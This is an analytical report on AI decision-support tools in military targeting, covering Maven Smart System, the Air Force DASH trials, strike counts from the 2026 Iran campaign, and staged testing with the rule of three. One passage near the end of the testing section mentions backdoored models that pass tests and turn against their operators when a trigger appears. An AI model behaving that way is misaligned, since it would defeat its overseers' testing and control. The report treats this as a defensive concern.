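# Staged deployment of AI decision-support tools in defence and intelligence: speed against human oversight

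## What are AI decision-support tools, and which decisions do they shape?

AI decision-support tools are programs that give people information, alerts or recommendations for decisions those people formally make. In armed forces and intelligence agencies, the tools mark vehicles in drone video, warn of unusual activity, propose targets and rank the aircraft that could attack those targets. Militaries also use them for supply, maintenance and war games. Most of the dispute about the tools concerns targeting, which means choosing what to attack and matching a weapon or other response to it.

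Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date decision-support software to the 1970s, when programmers wrote its rules by hand. Current tools mostly learn patterns from large collections of data, which makes their output harder to check. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and an officer can redo the calculation by hand, but nobody can do that when a trained image model labels a grey shape as a rocket launcher. Such models are also prone to fail in surroundings unlike those they were designed for.

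In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the functions of these tools into describing (filtering and flagging relevant information), predicting (forecasting where enemy troops will move) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). One product may do all three. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) keep the word "support" because it is in common use, but they do not assume that the software strengthens the human role, since in some cases it appears to weaken it.

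### Tools and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support tool leaves the action to a person, so if it presents a civilian as a combatant, harm follows only when that person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the two need different safeguards. Designers and commanders make an autonomous weapon safer by limiting its target types, area and running time in advance, or by giving an operator a way to stop it. The safety of a decision-support tool depends on whether the user can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

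The boundary between supporting a decision and making it can depend on a system's mode. In manual mode, the American Patriot air-defence system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to fire. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, 3000.09, draws a firmer line. It covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support tools, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They consider the omission a mistake because the software shapes the choice before the officer sees it. An officer who approves a target from a list of five has made a decision, but without seeing the target the software ranked sixth. Human staffs have always narrowed a commander's options too, so the objection is strongest where an officer can question a colleague's reasoning more easily than the software's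 ranking.

### Planned and emerging targets

The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) separates deliberate targeting, which handles planned targets, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that emerge during an operation.

A planned target is one that staff know about early enough to include in the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions. An order normally covers 24 hours of flying and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so a headquarters usually has about five orders at different stages, counting those whose results it is still assessing. Much of the work is done before an order is prepared. Analysts study target systems year-round, including in peacetime, and a target reaches the commander's prioritised list only after formal checks on its legality and the intelligence behind it.

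An emerging target turns up too late for the order, or changes in a way that upsets the plan. Staff may then have to finish the whole process in minutes. According to Air Force doctrine, the steps are the same in substance but run faster and often in parallel. The doctrine also lists the drawbacks, which are less time to choose fuses and angles of attack, aircraft diverted with unsuitable munitions, and a higher risk of collateral damage or harm to friendly troops.

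The Air Force also cautions against equating planned targets with fixed ones and emerging targets with mobile ones. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a building may become a target only when a particular person enters it. Planned and emerging targets differ in how much warning the staff had. A force that buys software for urgent cases will also have it available when there is more time.

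### One target, step by step

The US Air Force uses six steps for emerging targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The example below applies them to a truck carrying a missile launcher that drives out of a shed. It links the steps to the functions of Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for combining intelligence and managing targets, as described in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

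Before any video appears on a screen, commanders have set priorities among targets, and intelligence staff have decided which road a drone will film. A computer-vision model, trained to recognise objects in images, then finds a truck in the video, draws a box around it and labels it. An analyst accepts or rejects the label.

To fix the target, staff must establish what the truck is and exactly where it is. They may want a second sensor on it, and somebody has to decide whether to take that sensor off another task. The software overlays data from the different sources on one map. People judge whether the combined evidence meets the standard for positive identification and estimate how long the truck will stay exposed. Tracking keeps that identification attached to the right vehicle. Software can update the position as the truck moves, but if the sensors lose it behind a row of warehouses,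 staff have to go back a step or two, because the next truck to come out may be a different one.

The step that the Air Force calls "target" can take the longest. Software lists the aircraft and missiles within reach and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, while other programs estimate the weapon's effect and the likely damage nearby. Staff check the location against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, choose a weapon, and get approval from an authorised officer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which new intelligence suggests that the target is about to leave. The analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already on station, and the tool returns one, with a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then have to weigh the risk that the target escapes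 against the added danger to civilians.

The engagement begins with an order, which a user of a modern platform can send from the same screen. The force also confirms once more that the target is hostile. After the attack, sensors observe the site again. Software can help estimate the damage, and analysts decide whether to recommend a second attack. The Air Force defines this last step in terms of the effect the commander wanted. An assessment of blast damage may not show whether the truck carried a launcher at all.

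### Intelligence work behind the target

Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting. A tool can therefore strongly influence a strike without being connected to any weapon.

Image analysis is the best-known case. By 2019 American drones had gathered more than 4 million hours of video in the Middle East. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the firm's imagery. Software that flags objects of interest in effect determines which small part of this material a person will see. Analysts can correct a wrong label they see, but they are much less likely to notice a vehicle the software missed.

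Warning tools detect departures from the usual pattern so that people can examine them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, uses AI to point its analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" in near real time. Palantir, the company that builds the American military's platform, advertises a simpler mechanism in another product, MetaConstellation. Users write their own rules, and the system notifies them when incoming data satisfy one.

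Some decision-support tools help compile watchlists of people. SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme, reportedly used records from Pakistan's mobile phone network to score users by how closely their calls and travel resembled those of couriers for terrorist organisations. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that such scores informed drone strikes, and that the programme was probably only one part of how the United States identified targets. Face recognition also helps identify people, but at closer range. Clearview AI has offered its system to Ukraine, where Wood and colleagues expect it would help to identify the dead, pick out possible enemy combatants and screen people at checkpoints.

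Database upkeep gets less attention but affects nearly everything else. Air Force staff use stored records of enemy units, target lists and the no-strike list, and separate teams keep each of these current. Software can supply information for this work. The company Primer, for example, markets a tool that filters intercepted Russian speech, translates it, and summarises the places, people and weapons mentioned. But faster processing does not correct an outdated record. If a database still lists a barracks that the troops have left, an attack can target the wrong building even if every later step runs correctly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways include outdated data among the faults that can feed directly into decisions on the use of force.

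### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Palantir became its main industrial partner soon after Google withdrew in 2018. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, which includes the models that recognise targets. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see the results.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the platform data from 179 sources in 2024, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number has risen considerably since. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) lists drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and the state of supplies among the inputs. Users see one map with the yellow boxes, the positions of friendly forces and ranked strike options. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said the same work used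 to run across eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

Language models also let users ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and draft courses of action. The AI company Anthropic supplied the model, Claude. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon ordered its vendors in 2026 to remove Claude from their military products, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

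CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. Its most striking evidence comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff. This result concerns efficiency, and CSIS cites no count of wrongly chosen targets alongside it, so the claim about rigour has much less support than the claim about speed.

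Use of the platform has spread quickly. In May 2024 the plan was for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later there were more than 20,000. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, and linked the growth to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Vincent reports that the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level from 1 October. The total does not show how many of these people work on targets, because it counts all users alike and the platform is also used for logistics, force readiness and budgeting, as Stanley has described (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

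Other forces have comparable systems. Israel has Gospel, which proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets, and Lavender, which scores people. Ukraine's armed forces use Delta, a domestically built system that puts reports from drones, satellites and observers on a shared map. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had acquired a version of the Maven Smart System for its Allied Command Operations.

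### Errors and safeguards

A false positive is a person, place or event wrongly marked as a threat or target, such as a farm truck that the software labels as a launcher. A false negative is a real threat or target that the tool fails to mark. Many tools give each object a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the tool flags it. Lowering the threshold makes the same tool catch more launchers but also flag more farm trucks, and raising it does the reverse.

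Some false positives are also harder for a reviewer to catch than others. Air Force doctrine distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional ones, meaning what it does and for whom. Function is often impossible to observe directly, and the Air Force accepts that conclusions about it can be quite speculative. A vision model may therefore correctly identify a large building with a perimeter wall while the target list is wrong about who uses it.

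Armed forces can try to contain such errors in several ways, alone or together. Staged deployment gives a tool more users or more influence only after it passes a set test. Alert-only use limits a tool to drawing attention to something, without ranking, recommending or starting an action. Multi-step human review requires two or more people or offices to check a tool's output before anyone acts on it.

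## How fast do these decisions really have to be?

Every safeguard on a decision-support tool takes some time, but a headquarters that plans to bomb a factory usually has days. The usual objection, that war leaves no time for safeguards, is true for a ship's crew with a missile a minute away. For most of the targets that American forces struck in Iran in 2026, the time available was closer to days than to a minute.

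### How much time each decision allows

Missile defence has the shortest deadlines. If a missile skims the sea at 300 metres a second and a ship's radar picks it up at the horizon, 25 kilometres away, it arrives 83 seconds later. The crew has to fire well before then, because the interceptor needs time to fly out. If they wait too long they may lose the ship, but a rushed decision can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel, as O'Connor recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). No second office can check a radar picture in 83 seconds, so careful review of the software has to come earlier, during testing and when commanders write the rules for automatic fire.

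Leaders warned of a nuclear attack have only minutes to decide how to respond, mainly because governments want the option of launching before impact. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Detecting the launch, confirming it and reaching the president take up part of that time. A president who waits may lose land-based missiles to the incoming warheads. But submarines at sea would very probably survive and could still retaliate, and past false alarms are a strong reason to wait.

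Moving targets also allow minutes for a decision, though how many varies a great deal. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be ten kilometres away after ten minutes, so if nobody is watching it, an approval that takes ten minutes is useless. If a drone is following the truck, staff can take longer, but the drone has to stay with it. The loss from waiting may be small, since the force may find the truck again the next day, or severe, if the truck carries a missile that its crew is about to fire at a base.

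Decisions about attacking fixed structures can usually take hours or days. A bridge will be in the same place next week, and a postponed attack can usually go into a later air tasking order. Exceptions include a house where a commander is spending one night. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue that AI could greatly shorten the 72 hours needed to plan a day of air operations. They expect the main benefit to be that aircraft could respond sooner to new needs, which matters little for a target like the bridge. Delay does make the intelligence older, however, so a check made weeks in advance needs repeating shortly before the attack.

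### How much time the software saves

The best-known figure is the 18th Airborne Corps' comparison of about 20 people with a 2003 staff of some 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit it to a 2024 analysis by their own centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They date the result to 2022, but CSIS places it in exercises in 2023 and 2024. The corps' first experiment with the platform, in August 2020, did not go especially well, so the result took years of joint work by soldiers and software engineers.

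The comparison counts people and gives no time per target. The 2003 staff were also fighting a war, using the sensors and networks of that period, so software is only one of several differences between the two groups. The corps was planning artillery and missile strikes, which are significantly simpler to plan than air attacks. Faster targeting can also shift the delay elsewhere. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units that fire sooner will run out of ammunition sooner, while much of the data needed to resupply them sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

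Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran as head of Central Command, made a broader claim on 11 March 2026. He said that AI tools could turn processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, into seconds, while people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he did not identify the systems, specify any process other than sifting data, or say how long the final decisions took. The length of those decisions matters because faster software can make human review look like the cause of delay, even when the review is no slower than before. If software cuts the collection of data on a target from five hours to five seconds, and an officer then reviews the result for 20 minutes, the review goes from a small part of the total time to nearly all of it.

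### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has published more detailed measurements from a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams get about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Air Force crews then use the tools in simulations. According to ExecutiveGov, crews in the first trial, in 2025, ran a combat scenario with their existing tools to set a baseline, then a similar one with the prototypes. The Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made, though some of the improvement may come from practice, since crews used the prototypes second.

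The second trial, in July 2025, tested tools that match a weapon to a target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), said that human staff produced three courses of action (plans for which aircraft and weapons do what) in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense compared plans per second and calculated a 400-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, put the gain at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The size of the gain depends on what one counts, and the 400-fold figure is of little use to a commander who needs one good plan.

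Reports on quality also differ. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. It adds that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent. Claude was more reserved, telling reporters that the AI's plans were not necessarily workable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if human plans often fail too, but a crew needs more expertise to catch subtle errors than absurd ones.

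The number of solutions these tools generate also makes review difficult. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need 50 minutes to read those for one problem. The tools ranked their solutions, so a crew would look at the first few and rely on the ranking for the rest.

In the third trial, in September 2025, people and AI tools had to produce complete courses of action for harder cases, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the tools took less than a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 percent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

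Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the American, Canadian and British participants under stress and given them tasks outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew, while the company with the best tool had cleaned and reformatted the briefing material so that its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Henley adds that people had to introduce weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it, and weather caused the kind of error that Claude described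 in the second trial's plans. The 97 percent is therefore good evidence that software can beat a strained crew on well-prepared data, but weak evidence about how many plans would work in a war.

In May 2026 the Air Force chained three kinds of tool to classify incoming reports, match weapons to them and generate courses of action. One battle manager said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking but completed five or six in that time with the tool. This is one participant's account, and the data analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* does not give times or the share of usable plans for the July 2026 trial.

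If we take the third trial's results at face value, the tools saved about 18 minutes per problem. That can decide whether an attack on a launcher about to drive off is possible, but it is less than 0.5% of a 72-hour planning cycle.

### What the strike counts measure

The pace of the American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026, is the main wartime evidence for faster targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* gives the first-day count from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The later totals come from successive editions of the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM). Two of those editions reached the public through WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026). The daily averages below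 are rough because the totals are rounded.

| Period | Targets struck since the start | Average per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 | Caine, in U.S. Air Force |
| First 48 hours | over 1,250 | 250 | CENTCOM, in WDEF |
| First 13 days | about 6,000 | 430 | CENTCOM |
| First 29 days | over 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| First 33 days | over 12,300 | 325 | CENTCOM, in Kurdistan24 |
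| First 38 days | over 13,000 | 140 | CENTCOM |

O'Connor gives 13,000 for the first month, which runs about a week ahead of Central Command's figures.

The first day was by far the busiest, and staff had prepared longest for it. Caine called the operation the "culmination of months" and spoke of hundreds of preplanned targets, according to The Washington Times (2026). The first-day total is therefore poor evidence of how quickly anyone could find and approve a new target. Aircraft and crews also limit the pace, since some bombers flew round trips to Iran of more than 30 hours. Cooper described the opening as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq (Bloomberg, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). By that measure, American forces managed more than half as much in 2003 without the Maven Smart System, though with far larger staffs.

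Central Command's sheet of 6 April lists the types of target and aircraft. It does not count missed targets, mistaken targets or civilian deaths, and it does not mention AI, so it cannot show how many strikes depended on the software or how many should never have happened. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a force cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse if it does not assess the effects of such operations.

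### Pressure from the enemy and pressure from the plan

An enemy creates time pressure when it launches a missile or moves a launcher, and a force creates its own when it decides to strike many targets in a short period. The officer may feel the same urgency in both cases. Extra reviewers cannot slow an incoming missile, but a force can relieve a crowded strike schedule by adding reviewers, checking targets earlier or shortening the target list.

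A single team checking a thousand targets in 24 hours, one at a time, would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes per target. If staff checked the targets during the months of preparation, they could spend days on each and repeat only the essential checks on the morning of the attack.

Caine's final figures allow a rough estimate of how often the enemy determined how quickly staff had to decide in Iran. Of more than 13,000 targets, over 4,000 were dynamic, or emerging, according to LatestLY and Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That share, a little under a third, is probably an upper limit, because some of these targets would have stayed where they were for hours or days, even though staff learned of them late. For the other 9,000 or so, the deadline came mostly from the plan.

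Commanders can have good reasons for choosing a high tempo. Once the first bombs fall, leaders scatter and crews hide their launchers, so attacking many sites at once preserves surprise. This is a reason to fly the attacks close together, but it does not require rushed target checks. The school in Minab, which a strike hit on the first day, was a building, so it could not have moved while someone checked the target again.

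The software itself can add to the pressure. If a tool proposes 400 targets a day and the staff can properly vet 100, the backlog grows by 300 a day. The headquarters can then hire more people, discard proposals or cut the time for each check to a quarter. Only cutting the time keeps the number of strikes high without new staff, so it will be tempting wherever leaders judge a campaign by the number of targets struck.

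### Does speed bring victory?

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory. He told O'Connor that forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether striking more of them faster achieves the aims of a war. He also thinks operators have exceedingly little time for review, and expects mistakes as a result.

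The course of the war gives him some support. In November 2026, almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers risked the Strait of Hormuz. In July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Faster approvals help little when a force is short of worthwhile targets. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, similarly concludes that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with AI.

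The military side replies that a slower force loses targets and lives. DefenseScoop reports that, ten days into the war, Caine said Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. Thirteen American service members died in the campaign, some in a drone attack in Kuwait, and every launcher destroyed before it fired may have prevented more deaths. But the percentages don't isolate the effect of speed. Iran may have been saving its missiles or running short of them, and the number of American aircraft would have mattered however quickly strikes were approved.

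The clearest case of speed protecting people involves warnings. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that he credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, the serving Air Force officer who wrote it, values that speed but also insists that analysts must know when to question the machine. A false warning may lead a pilot to abandon a mission needlessly, but a false target nomination can kill the people in a building, so Conley's example supports fast alerts much more than fast approval of strikes.

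Feldstein's objection is also limited, because the war's outcome does not prove that slower targeting would have worked better. Bombing may have been unable to achieve those aims at any speed. But the outcome weakens the argument that hurried checks on fixed targets are justified because they help win the war, since American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days and the war was still going on in November.

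## How can a tool be introduced in stages?

In a staged deployment, engineers first test a tool on past cases and then run it on live data with its output hidden. Next, the tool may raise alerts, and later it may recommend targets that people review in full. More units receive it only after these stages. A force that follows this order finds most errors before a wrong label can hurt anyone.

### From past cases to wider use

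Each force has to choose its own pass marks based on how serious a mistake would be. For example, a commander might accept at most one wrong label in a hundred from a tool that marks missile launchers in drone video.

Tests on past cases come first because they are cheap and harm nobody. Analysts collect old footage in which they have since identified every object, and they withhold part of it from the developers so that the model can't learn from it. They count false positives and false negatives separately for each kind of terrain, season and sensor. The tool moves to the next stage if it stays within the error limits in every group, not just on average, and does at least as well as analysts did on the same footage. A tool that is right in 99 percent of desert scenes but mislabels half the vehicles in snow goes back to the developers, or the force restricts it to deserts.

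Silent running means operating the tool on live data while hiding its output from decision-makers. Staff work as before, and a separate team later compares the tool's labels with the staff's decisions and with what each object proved to be. Where the tool and the staff disagree, either may be wrong, so the team has to examine those cases closely. It also has to re-examine a random sample of scenes in which neither detected anything, or it will not find the launchers that both missed. Live data reveal faults that do not show up in archived data, such as a video feed that arrives late. The tool passes if it stays within the limit over enough cases. If it makes clearly more errors than it did on the archive, the new data differ from the old, and the developers have to find out how.

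In alert-only use, analysts see the tool's marks for the first time, so the test now includes their behaviour. Evaluators measure how many alerts appear per shift, how long each takes to check, and how many launchers analysts find with and without the tool. The tool is given more influence if analysts find more launchers without more false positives and can still keep up with the alerts. If they switch it off, or accept alerts without looking, it returns to silent running. This stage can still do harm, because even a bare alert steers attention.

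When the tool starts to recommend targets, reviewers check each one against the original evidence and give the recommendation itself no weight. The main measure is the share of approved targets that turn out to be wrong, which should be no higher than under the old process. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue that evaluators should test the model together with its data, interface, operators, chain of command and pace of work. A model that does well on a fixed benchmark may do badly when staff have thousands of outputs to process and seconds for each, so the trial has to run at the pace the force expects in war. Evaluators can also plant wrong targets among the recommendations. If reviewers approve them, the tool goes back to alert-only use.

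Wider use can mean more users, a new region or lighter review. A force that changes all of these at once will not know which one caused a rise in errors, so it should change one at a time and keep checking a random sample of the tool's outputs. In a new region the tool starts again with silent running, while units elsewhere continue to use it.

### How many clean cases are enough?

A tool that makes no error in *n* test cases may simply have been lucky. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would be only 5% likely:

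(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thus 300 error-free cases support the claim "below 1%", and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the team needs roughly 470 cases to support "below 1%".

The difference between the two claims matters in a large campaign. If a tool had proposed all of the 13,000 or so targets that American forces struck in Iran, about 130 would have been wrong at an error rate of 1%, and about 13 at 0.1%. A sample of a few hundred cases, like the one Israeli officers reportedly checked before Lavender was widely used, is too small to establish the lower rate, even if the tool makes no errors in it.

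The team also has to count 300 frames of the same truck as one case, because whatever causes an error in one frame probably causes it in the others. It can't use a clean record on false positives to judge how many launchers the tool misses. To support the claim that the tool misses fewer than 1% of launchers, the team needs 300 real ones, which takes five months if the drones film two a day.

The rule also assumes that wartime cases resemble the test cases. Suppose a model makes no errors in 3,000 desert cases, which supports an error rate below 0.1%. The war then spreads, and one case in ten comes from a forest where the model is wrong 20% of the time. The overall error rate is now about 2%, twenty times the bound, and testing more desert cases would not have revealed this. An enemy causes such shifts on purpose, with decoys and camouflage.

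An update has a similar effect because it produces a different model. Retraining the model to recognise trucks under nets may change how it labels trucks in the open, so the old version's clean cases do not count for the new one. Rerunning the archive tests may take only hours. The force can then avoid a gap in service by keeping the old version in use while the new one runs silently beside it.

Sabotage is harder to test for. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of tampered models that behave normally in tests and work against their operators only when a particular trigger appears. Good results in tests that lack the trigger are no evidence that a model is free of such tampering, so a force also has to control who can alter the model and its training data.

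### Maven's first deployments

Project Maven went from formal approval to war zones in eight months, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, approved it in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year. Kraus mentions no error rate that the software had to reach before it was deployed.

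The team had trained its models on thousands of hours of archived drone video, but the first live scenes looked different. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, described more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that the model had not seen before, in remarks republished by UAS Vision. He considered the first five days in a real location essential for refining the algorithm. A December 2017 press report, reposted by Deep Blue Horizon (2017), covered a trial in the Middle East with a small ScanEagle drone. A few days in, the software identified about 60 percent of objects correctly. After about a week the figure was around 80 percent, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Engineers had updated the software several times by then, so the 80 percent figure applies to a version only days old. As in silent running, the software processed live data,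 but analysts were already working with its output.

In Somalia, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. But Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. This need not contradict the 80 percent figure, because the two figures may measure different things. For example, a model that marks 80 of 100 real vehicles and 100 bushes as vehicles has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 56 percent of its detections are wrong.

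Under a staged deployment, a tool would go back to silent running if operators unplugged it. Maven instead expanded from half a dozen locations in the Middle East and Africa a year after it began, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018), to more than 60 sites in 2018.

The effect on civilians is hard to establish. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm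 rose after its introduction. It is unclear whether the software contributed to that rise, because the number of strikes that used it is classified and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in the same year.

A controlled introduction can separate a tool's effect from the effects of other changes. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI support, so any other change in medicine affected both groups alike (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Doctors diagnosed 12% fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain.

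A headquarters could copy the design by randomly choosing each day which teams of analysts get the tool. Follow-up would be the difficult part, because an army may never learn who was in a building it destroyed, whereas a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System for targeting, came closer to a staged approach. Its Scarlet Dragon series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now runs three times a year, according to the Department of War. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a "crawl-walk-run" sequence that starts with basic simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

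Engineers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so they soon saw whether a change had helped. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. On a practice range, the organisers can count every error because they placed the targets themselves. Nobody has such a record in combat, so a force that first encounters this kind of fault there may not recognise it.

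The published results, however, are mostly about speed. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and the comparison of 20 people with the staff of 2003 measured the same thing. C4ISRNET reports that passing a target along now takes less than a minute. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds for each one.

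Probasco deliberately left out operational details, so the corps may well have counted false positives without publishing them. But no civilians live on a firing range, so an exercise there cannot show how well staff recognise a family living next to a launcher. The Pentagon has also claimed a gain in assessing civilian surroundings, with new tools reportedly cutting the time needed to validate information about them by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy.

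CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) records the Pentagon's decision, reported in April 2026, to make the platform a program of record, meaning an established acquisition programme. Tens of thousands of people already had accounts by then.

### What the rules require

Under the American Directive 3000.09, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must have demonstrated appropriate performance "under realistic conditions", in the words of the Department of War. The directive does not cover decision-support tools. The defence act for 2026 provides for a new Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to pay in the meantime for more testing of tools that contribute to the use of force.

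In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and gave a monthly Barrier Removal Board the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats such barriers, including those in testing, as "operational risks".

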